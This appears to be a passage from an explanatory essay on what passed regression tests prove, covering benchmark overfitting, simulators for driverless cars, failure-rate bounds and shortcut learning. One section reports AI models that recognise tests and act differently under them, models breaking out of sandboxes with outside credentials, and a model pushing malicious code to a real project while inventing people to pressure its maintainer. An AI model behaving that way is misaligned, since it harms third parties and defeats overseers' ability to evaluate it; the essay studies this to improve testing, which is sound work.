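There is good evidence that overfitting to a reused test set is less of a problem in practice than these results suggest. By 2019 researchers had spent years comparing image-recognition models on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. If years of reuse had produced false progress,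 the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new set, which makes it a problem of representation rather than reuse.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during a contest, and the organisers rank them on another part at the end. The two scores were mostly close, even though entrants made many submissions.

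These findings give only limited reassurance about fixes. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so for a model that is right three-quarters of the time, luck typically moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points. On ten questions, luck moves the engineer's score by about 13 points, so choosing the luckiest candidate raises her score far more than it would on ImageNet. Researchers also did not train their models on the ImageNet test images, whereas a team making a test-based fix starts from the failures in its suite and may train on them directly. The team has to check separately whether such a fix works on other cases.

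With language models, tests can also leak into the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark built from real bug reports in public software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks but 53% on tasks from projects outside it, which suggests that the models partly remembered the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce the original fix or task details for some problems.

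Developers also select the best of many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis. A private regression suite is less likely to leak than a public benchmark, provided the company keeps its own bug reports and test logs out of the next model's training data.

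### From the simulator to the road

The fourth premise usually holds for an ordinary program. The library's late-fee calculation gives the same answer on the test computer as on the one at the front desk. The premise is less certain for driverless cars because much of their testing happens in simulation, where engineers can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times without putting anyone at risk.

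The simplest simulation replays a recorded encounter, with everyone else on the road following their recorded paths. This works until the new software does something the old software did not. Suppose the old version drove on past a school bus and the new one waits. In the recording, the driver behind had a clear road, so in the replay that driver runs into the back of the waiting car. To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how the driver would have reacted, and the test result then depends on that model as well as on the car's software. Simulated camera and lidar readings also differ from real ones, which matters most when the fault was a failure to recognise something, such as a flashing light.

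Tests of coding assistants have the same problem. When a new model takes a step that differs from the recorded session, there is no recorded response to return. OpenAI has a second language model generate one, using a snapshot of the user's files and the responses in the recording.

Researchers can measure how well a simulator predicts what happens on the road. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated encounters between a driverless car and a pedestrian, then staged some of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. In this small set of tests, more than 90% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 60% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there. Even an error of a few per cent in the simulated passes is far too large when a company wants to show that its cars almost never pass a stopped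 school bus.

A simulation can also leave out part of the system, such as the remote agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

### Language models that suspect a test

Another reason language models can behave differently in testing and in use is that the input may contain clues that the situation is a test, such as an oddly convenient task or company files that are too tidy. A model shows test awareness when its written reasoning, or a measurement of its internal activity, indicates that it is treating the situation as a test. Test awareness can change what the model does, but it does not always do so.

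Test awareness is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's newest model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. The technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), covers a wider set of properties that let people catch an AI system misbehaving. It finds that many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports similar findings for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

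Anthropic tests each model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks can be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. It is harder to conclude from this drop that Anthropic has almost removed the failure, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

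The drop from 21% to 3.1% could mean that Mythos 5.2 breaks out less often in general, or that it breaks out only when it does not suspect a test. If suspicion always stops the model from breaking out, and without suspicion it breaks out as often as Mythos 5.1 did, then suspicion in about 85% of scenarios would account for the whole drop. In that case, the fix would have achieved nothing that carries over to real use.

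In a separate set of tests, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases where test awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If test awareness also shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and the model never broke out in those, its breakout rate in the remaining 57% would be about 5.4%. That is still a quarter of the rate for Mythos 5.1, so on these assumptions most of the improvement is real.

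This calculation is weak because it treats test awareness as unrelated to how easy it is to break out. The scenarios that look most like tests may be the ones where breaking out is easiest, and there the model might have broken out nearly every time without test awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic measured how common test awareness was but gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour.

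One way to estimate the effect is to vary only the clue. peralice took a task on which models tend to use a forbidden shortcut and added one line at the start, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Drop between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

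The added line had little effect on the older model but a large effect on the newer one. A company whose tests were as obvious as that line would have measured twice the improvement that appeared without it. The exact figures should not carry much weight, because peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. Still, the design is good, and a company could apply it to a whole regression suite.

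Even experts with access to the models can disagree about what caused an improvement. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one of those runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

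Anthropic later turned this failure into a test by restarting models from a point in the transcript before the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

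Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is measuring, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be because a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is about. If it thinks an exercise tests persistence, for example, it might treat a warning as an obstacle to get past. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concluded that the tests remained useful for comparing models. On this evidence, a test suite is more reliable for comparing the failure rates of two versions than for predicting how often either will fail once deployed.

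Regression suites are especially vulnerable to this problem because teams keep them fixed so that results from different versions are comparable. OpenAI has found that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. If a team leaves its suite unchanged, the failure rate may fall partly because newer models are better at detecting tests. If the team makes the suite more realistic, it has to run the old model on the new suite before it can compare the two versions directly. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, but it still does not rely on behavioural tests alone.

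### What a failure and a pass each establish

Drawing a conclusion from a failed test requires far fewer assumptions than drawing one from a passed test. If the situation could arise in use and the oracle judged the output correctly, one failed test shows that the failure can still happen, however unrepresentative the rest of the suite is. A claim about the failure's rate may still be true. The oracle needs to be checked first, because it can reject correct outputs. When OpenAI audited a subset of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

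The July incident is a strong reason not to accept a company's excuse that its model failed only because it took the situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated versions of the exercise, the model frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do the same damage in real use.

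A passed test suite is strong evidence that a failure is gone only if the suite would probably have caught the failure had it remained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about assessments of whether a model has harmful aims, and it also applies to regression suites. Suppose an engineer thinks her fix has a 50% chance of having worked, and that a working fix would certainly pass. If her suite would catch a surviving fault 90% of the time, a pass raises her confidence in the fix to 91%. If it would catch the fault only 30% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to 59%. Detection could be this low because the tests are unrepresentative, the oracle is too lenient, the fix is overfitted or the model behaves differently under test.

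## How many passed tests are enough

Even if a suite satisfies all four premises, its size limits what passing it can show. A failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters will probably not appear in 300 tests, so passing all 300 is little evidence against it. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run of passes, and in a large fleet that rate can mean failures every day.

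### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with stopped school buses. A team tests it on n encounters, picked at random from the kinds it will meet in use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

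(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The result doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 1,000, because that probability depends on how likely the fix was to work before anyone tested it.

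If each car in a fleet of 3,000 meets one stopped school bus a day, the fleet will have 540,000 encounters in a 180-day school year.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Failures a school year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 | 5,400 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 540 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 54 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.003 | 0.54 |

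A suite of 3,000 tests contains only as many encounters as this fleet has in a day. The team can also start with the number of failures it would accept and calculate how many passes it needs. To support a limit of one failure a school year, it needs three times as many passes as the fleet has encounters in that year, or about 1.6 million. If the company then expands to 20,000 cars, the same passes support a limit of nearly seven failures a year, even though the software is no worse.

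A random sample of 3,000 tests may not even distinguish the new version from the old one. Suppose the old version failed once in 5,000 encounters, the rate worked out earlier for Waymo's cars under one guess about their exposure. It would have a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. This is why teams build regression suites around recorded failures, which the old version is known to get wrong. These suites are much better at detecting a fault that the fix left in place. But their tests aren't a random sample of what the fleet will encounter, so the team can't use the number of tests in the 3/n formula.

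### Tests that add less than they seem to

Teams often produce large test suites by varying a small number of recorded cases. Suppose a team starts with 30 school-bus encounters and makes 100 versions of each by changing the light, the traffic and the car's speed. If the car handles either all versions of an encounter correctly or none, the team has 3,000 passes but only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 10, or 300 failures a day.

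Correlation still matters when it is weaker than this. Suppose the car fails in half the versions of some encounters and never fails in the others. A hundred versions are more than enough to tell which kind an encounter is, but the team has still examined only 30 encounters. Up to 10% of all encounters could be the bad kind, which would put the overall failure rate at up to 5%. Another hundred versions of each encounter would hardly change this limit, while 30 new encounters would halve it.

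Gaps in coverage can do as much damage. If one real encounter in ten happens in the dark and the suite has no dark scenes, 3,000 passes limit the failure rate in daylight to 1 in 1,000 but put no limit on the rate in the dark. The car could fail at every bus it meets in the dark, about 300 a day, and still pass the suite. Passing 30 dark scenes would limit the failure rate in the dark to 1 in 10, which still allows about 30 failures a day.

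An unreliable oracle also weakens the bound. If it catches only 40% of failures, as the monitor for cheating did in the earlier example, the 3,000 passes count as 1,200, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1 in 400.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is likely in the lifetime of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate as less than one in a billion per hour of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure,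 and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures.

For a team that fixes each fault as it finds it, extrapolating from the improvement so far may not make the testing any more practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested a program and removed the bug they found. The chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed. Each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

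Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no view about how often a program fails and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is 1 in 2 when t equals t₀. In the invented fleet, 3,000 passes amount to one day of encounters, so the chance of a first day without failures is 1 in 2, and the chance of a school year without failures is 1 in 181.

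They also pointed out that most models of how software improves assume every fix works. A fix may instead introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. They saw no way to become confident that this had not happened except to run the new version for a long time. They cited data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fleet of 3,000 cars running around the clock would hit each such fault about every 20 months.

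For driverless cars, the best-known calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a test, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is:

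n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is far greater if people die along the way, as they would at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate at the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

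Fleets have grown since then. At its October 2025 pace of two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. Testing for more common outcomes, such as injuries, takes much less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, about four million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse than they do. Waymo's fleet drives that far in two weeks. A company can therefore quickly get statistical evidence about common failures from the road, but evidence about deaths takes years.

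Simulation makes some of the older limits seem less severe. If a simulated school-bus encounter takes 30 seconds to compute, a thousand computers can run three million of them in 25 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their paper after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right. If one simulated pass in a thousand would have been a failure on the road, three million passes can't support a failure rate limit of one in a million.

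They also complained that other writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what a team can show depends on the system, the evidence it can collect and how much testing it has the resources to do. For a given claim and level of confidence, a team can calculate how many tests are necessary and then judge whether running them is practical.

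### Whether the old version's miles count

Waymo would update its software many times in the two years and eight months its fleet would need to drive 275 million miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, Strigini noted that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Under a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero, so a company that updates its cars every few months would never finish. But counting all the old miles in full would be dangerous. For example, the miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 did not reveal the school-bus fault that Waymo traced to that month's release.

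Bayesian inference can give the old miles some weight. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it using test results. The prior is hard to choose because hardly anyone can justify a precise probability for every rate, and when there are no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement that the team can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some level. The method then gives the least favourable result among all the priors that fit this statement.

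In the invented fleet, suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any testing, that their fix has removed the failure completely. They want to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of probability just above 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would be easier to detect and a lower one would meet the target anyway. After n passes, their confidence is:

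0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

The engineers' confidence in the fix reaches 95% after about 750 passes, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If they had started out only 10% confident, they would have needed about 5,100. Their initial confidence has to come from something other than these tests, such as an analysis of the cause, or they will be counting the same evidence twice.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the RAND question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death were enough, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, 476 million miles were needed.

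They then supposed that the old version had driven those 69 million miles and that the company had replaced it. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it can count all the old miles and needs no new ones. If it is 99% confident, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, the new version must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed with no earlier miles to count.

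This last figure is higher even though the company has more evidence than before, because the company began with 90% confidence in the old version's design, while the only support for the new version is its relation to the old. There is a 20% chance that the new version is worse, and the old version's miles can't reduce that doubt, however well it drove. A company in this position would do better to assess the new version directly. The calculation also shows that even a small doubt about an update can require a lot more testing, since a 1% chance that it made things worse adds 19 million miles.

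The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 99% confidence that an update did no harm. An engineer who changes one rule, such as whether waiting for a bus takes priority over clearing its way, might be able to justify that confidence after checking everything that uses the rule. Doing so is much harder for a retrained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, says that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software probably can't support claims about a new version, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside it.

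Later work has extended the method but has not removed this difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers an easier case, in which the same car with the same software moves from winter to summer driving. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer is no more dangerous. With 90% confidence in that belief, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter scenarios helped less and less, because winter driving could not show whether summer was as safe. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

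### Predicting the next stretch of operation

A company deciding whether to keep its fleet on the road can ask how likely the fleet is to get through the next few months without a failure, and may not need to know the failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) estimates this likelihood with conservative Bayesian inference. The method starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, in which case it will never fail in the relevant way.

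Suppose this probability is 90%, and the invented fleet has run for 10 school days without a failure. The company wants to know how likely a failure is in the next 50. A frequent fault would probably have shown up in the first 10 days, and a very rare one would probably not show up in the next 50 either. The worst case is a fault in between, with a 31% chance of appearing in the first 10 days and an 84% chance of appearing in the next 50. Ten days without a failure reduce the probability that such a fault exists from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying 7% by 84% gives a 6% chance of a failure, so the company can be at least 94% confident of 50 days without one. The observer with no prior view, using the earlier formula, would put the chance of 50 days without a failure at 1 in 6.

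The same ratio holds at any scale. With 90% prior confidence, any period of safe operation supports 94% confidence in another period five times as long, if the fleet stays the same size. A company can use this to decide how long a small first stage of a rollout must run. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, it reaches the same number of encounters sooner, and a year of safe operation supports similar confidence in only about the next year and a half.

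These results hold only if the system and its use stay the same. An update restarts the count of safe operation, and the old version's record can help only by supporting the prior for the new one. Bishop and colleagues calculate that with a prior of 92%, a company can be 95% confident of safe operation for five times as long as the system has already run. With a prior of 82%, that period is only as long as the system has already run. A company that was 92% confident in the old version and is 89% confident that the update added no fault has a prior of about 82% for the new version. After the same amount of operation, it can therefore be 95% confident of safe operation for only a fifth as long as before.

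The assumption that a system may have no dangerous faults is also more plausible for some machines than others. Bishop and colleagues have in mind vehicles such as a crane that moves itself around a factory. They do not expect much prior confidence that cars on public roads are free of dangerous faults, and for those cars they use the method only as an approximation for early operation. An engineer might be fairly confident that one specific failure mode is gone without being as confident that the car has no dangerous faults.

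Prior confidence can be wrong, and most of the risk may come from the cases where it is. Strigini (2025) gives the example of certified aircraft models. If 90% crash at most once in 10 million flights but the other 10% crash once in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the bad models. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a real case in which the assessment before release was badly wrong.

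The same arithmetic shows that a small test suite can be very useful, because it can make it unlikely that a fix failed outright. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a fix has cut the failure rate to one in a million, and a 10% chance that it has left the rate at 1 in 100. Before any testing, the expected number of failures in the invented fleet is about three a day. After 300 passes on representative tests, the chance that the fix did not work drops to about half a per cent, and the expected number falls to one failure every six days. This holds even though, by the rule of three, 300 passes still allow a rate of 1 in 100.

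### Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

Importance sampling lets a team run more tests in the conditions where failures are likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for the extra tests. Suppose one school-bus encounter in 1,000 has a low sun behind the bus, and the car fails in one in ten of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a team would need to simulate about a million randomly chosen encounters to see 100 failures. If half the tests had a low sun, the team would see about 100 failures in 2,000 tests.

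Low sun is now 500 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated rate is 100/500 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In general, the weight of each test is the frequency of its conditions in real use divided by their frequency in the test suite. With these weights, a team can use tests aimed at a known weakness to estimate how often the fleet will fail.

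The estimate depends on these frequencies being accurate. If low sun actually occurs in one encounter in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Being wrong about where the failures are is a more serious problem. Suppose all 2,000 tests pass after a fix. The 1,000 low-sun tests limit the failure rate in low sun to 3 in 1,000, which adds at most three failures per million encounters overall. The other 1,000 tests cover all other conditions, so the failure rate there could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The low-sun tests are strong evidence that the known weakness is gone, but they don't help find new failures in other conditions.

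Because a language model's answers vary randomly, a team can also test it by asking the same question many times. Suppose the library chatbot answers 1,000 holiday questions correctly when asked each one once. If the engineer repeats each question many times, she may find that the chatbot gets some of them wrong once in 100 attempts. A suite that asks each question once would usually record those as passes.

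Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict how a model will behave on far more messages than anyone has tested. For each message, they measure the probability of the bad output, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to specific words. The highest probability rises with more messages, and they expect its negative logarithm to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and use it to extrapolate to larger numbers of messages.

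For example, suppose that the worst question in 100 gets a wrong answer 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the failure rate has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 will get a wrong answer 4.6% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 13% and the worst in a million about 26%. A chatbot that had passed all 1,000 tests would then still often get some questions wrong in ordinary use.

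Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they generated 100,000 requests, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of those requests, and checked the forecasts against results on as many as 90,000 others. Forecasts of the worst request's probability of producing a bad output were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad output across all the requests, when made from 1,000 tests, were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

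An estimate that may be off by a factor of 20 is too imprecise to show that a fleet meets a strict limit, but a company can use it as a warning that a failure absent from its tests is likely to appear in use. The chance of at least one bad output across many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up. A team that looked only for its worst test case would miss this risk.

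The forecasts have the same weaknesses as other extrapolations. They rely on only ten requests, so a different test set can give a noticeably different answer. If the most dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test set, the trend won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, but going from 1,000 tests to the billion or more messages ChatGPT receives in a week means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model adapt to its refusals.

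A company checking an update may find these measurements more useful for comparing versions than for forecasting. If the old and new versions both pass the same 1,000 tests, their pass counts are identical, but the underlying probabilities might show that the new version came much closer to failing some of them. That would be an early sign that the update had weakened something, although it would not cover kinds of message that the tests left out.

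## Whether a fix reaches beyond the cases it was built on

A fix generalises if it also works on cases of the same failure mode that nobody used in making or choosing it. A narrow fix works on the recorded cases and their near copies but few others. Both pass a suite built from the recorded cases, so a team can tell them apart only by testing the new version on other cases of the same failure.

### Measuring how far a fix reaches

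Suppose a librarian at another branch writes 200 questions about holiday opening without seeing the engineer's 40 questions or her fix. The old chatbot gets 50 of them wrong, and the new one gets 20 of those 50 right. The repair rate, meaning the share of the old chatbot's failures that the new one gets right, is 40% on these questions, compared with 100% on the engineer's own.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the new chatbot makes no new errors, it answers 85% of the librarian's questions correctly, up from 75%. The fix left most of the old failures in place, even though the overall result looks good.

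A team can measure the repair rate on cases increasingly unlike the recorded ones. The engineer might try rewordings of her forty questions, then holidays she hadn't included, then closures for other reasons, such as a burst pipe. How far the fix should reach depends on what she says it removed. Wrong answers about burst pipes count against a claim that the chatbot no longer sends visitors to a closed building, but not against a claim about holidays alone.

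### How training on failures can teach a shortcut

If the engineer fixes the chatbot by training it on her forty questions, training adjusts the weights until the answers are correct. Any change that achieves this will do, including a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training examples only because of something they happen to share. If all forty questions name a holiday on which the library is closed, the rule "say closed whenever the question names a holiday" works as well on them as "check the calendar".

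Many different rules would pass all the tests. Suppose the answer can depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether the question names a holiday, whether the calendar marks the day as closed, and whether the day is a Monday. These facts have eight combinations, and a rule answers "open" or "closed" for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The forty questions cover only two combinations, because they all name a holiday and concern a closed day, and only some of the days are Mondays. The regression suite's questions about ordinary open days cover two more. The other four combinations are untested, so 2^4 = 16 rules pass every test, including both the correct rule and the shortcut.

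Another thousand questions of the same kinds would still leave 16 possible rules. Four well-chosen questions would leave only the correct one. Two would be about a holiday when the library stays open, and two about a closure with no holiday, such as a staff training day. In each pair, one question would be about a Monday. A real chatbot does not pick among the 16 rules at random, and one that already reads calendars fairly well may settle on the correct rule, but the original tests give no evidence that it has.

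*How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which IBM researchers deliberately produced a shortcut of this kind by training models on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models then behaved safely under test but unsafely in real-world contexts, apparently because they had learned to respond to the style of a request and not to the harm in it.

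Training can also have effects well beyond the training examples. OpenAI applied its faulty goblin reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also appeared without it. A good fix can spread in the same way, so a team has no more reason to assume its fix is narrow than to assume it generalises.

### Different models that pass the same tests

The 16 rules are a small example of underspecification, which occurs when a training process can produce many models that do equally well on the available tests but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on the same photographs with the same settings, varying only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the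 training examples.

The copies' accuracy typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs, but by more than 2 points on pixelated versions. The ordinary test therefore could not show which copies were most accurate on pixelated photographs. Models that detect diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

The size of the effect depended on the change. When the researchers altered the brightness of the photographs, the copies still performed much alike. The models were also small by today's standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current chatbot or driverless car. The general problem remains, because a test suite can only constrain the behavior its cases exercise.

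A passed suite is therefore evidence about only one set of weights. If the company retrains the model for an unrelated reason, the next version may pass the same suite even though the fix works on fewer cases outside it. The company can look for this problem by applying the same fix several times with different random seeds and comparing the resulting models on new inputs. If the models disagree on an input, the existing tests don't establish the right answer, so people can decide it and add the case to the suite. Training a large model from scratch several times would be too expensive, but repeating only the last stage of training may be affordable.

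### Ways to probe a fix

Rewording the recorded cases is the easiest test, since a language model can write thousands of paraphrases. It detects a fix that depends on particular words, but it can't detect the holiday shortcut, because a chatbot that always says "closed" on holidays will answer every paraphrase correctly. To catch that, the engineer also needs contrast cases, which make the smallest change that should alter the answer. She could keep the question and change the calendar so that the library is open. For a car, the contrast case might move the same row of cones onto the shoulder. If the car then avoids the open lane, it has learned to avoid cones rather than closed lanes.

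Changing the conditions, by contrast, means altering things that should make no difference. For example, the lane is still closed, but it is raining, the warning sign is missing, or half the cones are knocked over. This shows whether the fix depends on the conditions in the recordings, but only for conditions that somebody thought to change.

Real incidents that the team withholds from the people making the fix don't have this limit, but the team has to choose them carefully. If seven cars drove into the same closure on the same evening, the seven recordings are nearly copies of one case. A fix trained on five of them will probably pass on the other two, however it performs elsewhere. Withholding every recording from one closure gives a much better test, but it leaves engineers with fewer cases to learn from, and serious failures are already rare.

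Cases written by people who have not seen the fix avoid another bias. An engineer who taught the chatbot to read the calendar will tend to think of questions about the calendar, while a librarian who doesn't know about the fix will write down what visitors ask her.

Ribeiro and Lundberg combined several of these ideas in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). A person starts with a few test sentences, and a language model suggests more like them. Their tool, AdaTest, runs the suggestions on the model under test and shows the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid ones, and the language model uses those to suggest more. When this search exposes a bug, the team trains the tested model on the failures and then searches the repaired version again, because the repair may have taught the model a shortcut. In their experiments, people using the tool were five to ten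 times as effective at finding bugs as people using earlier methods.

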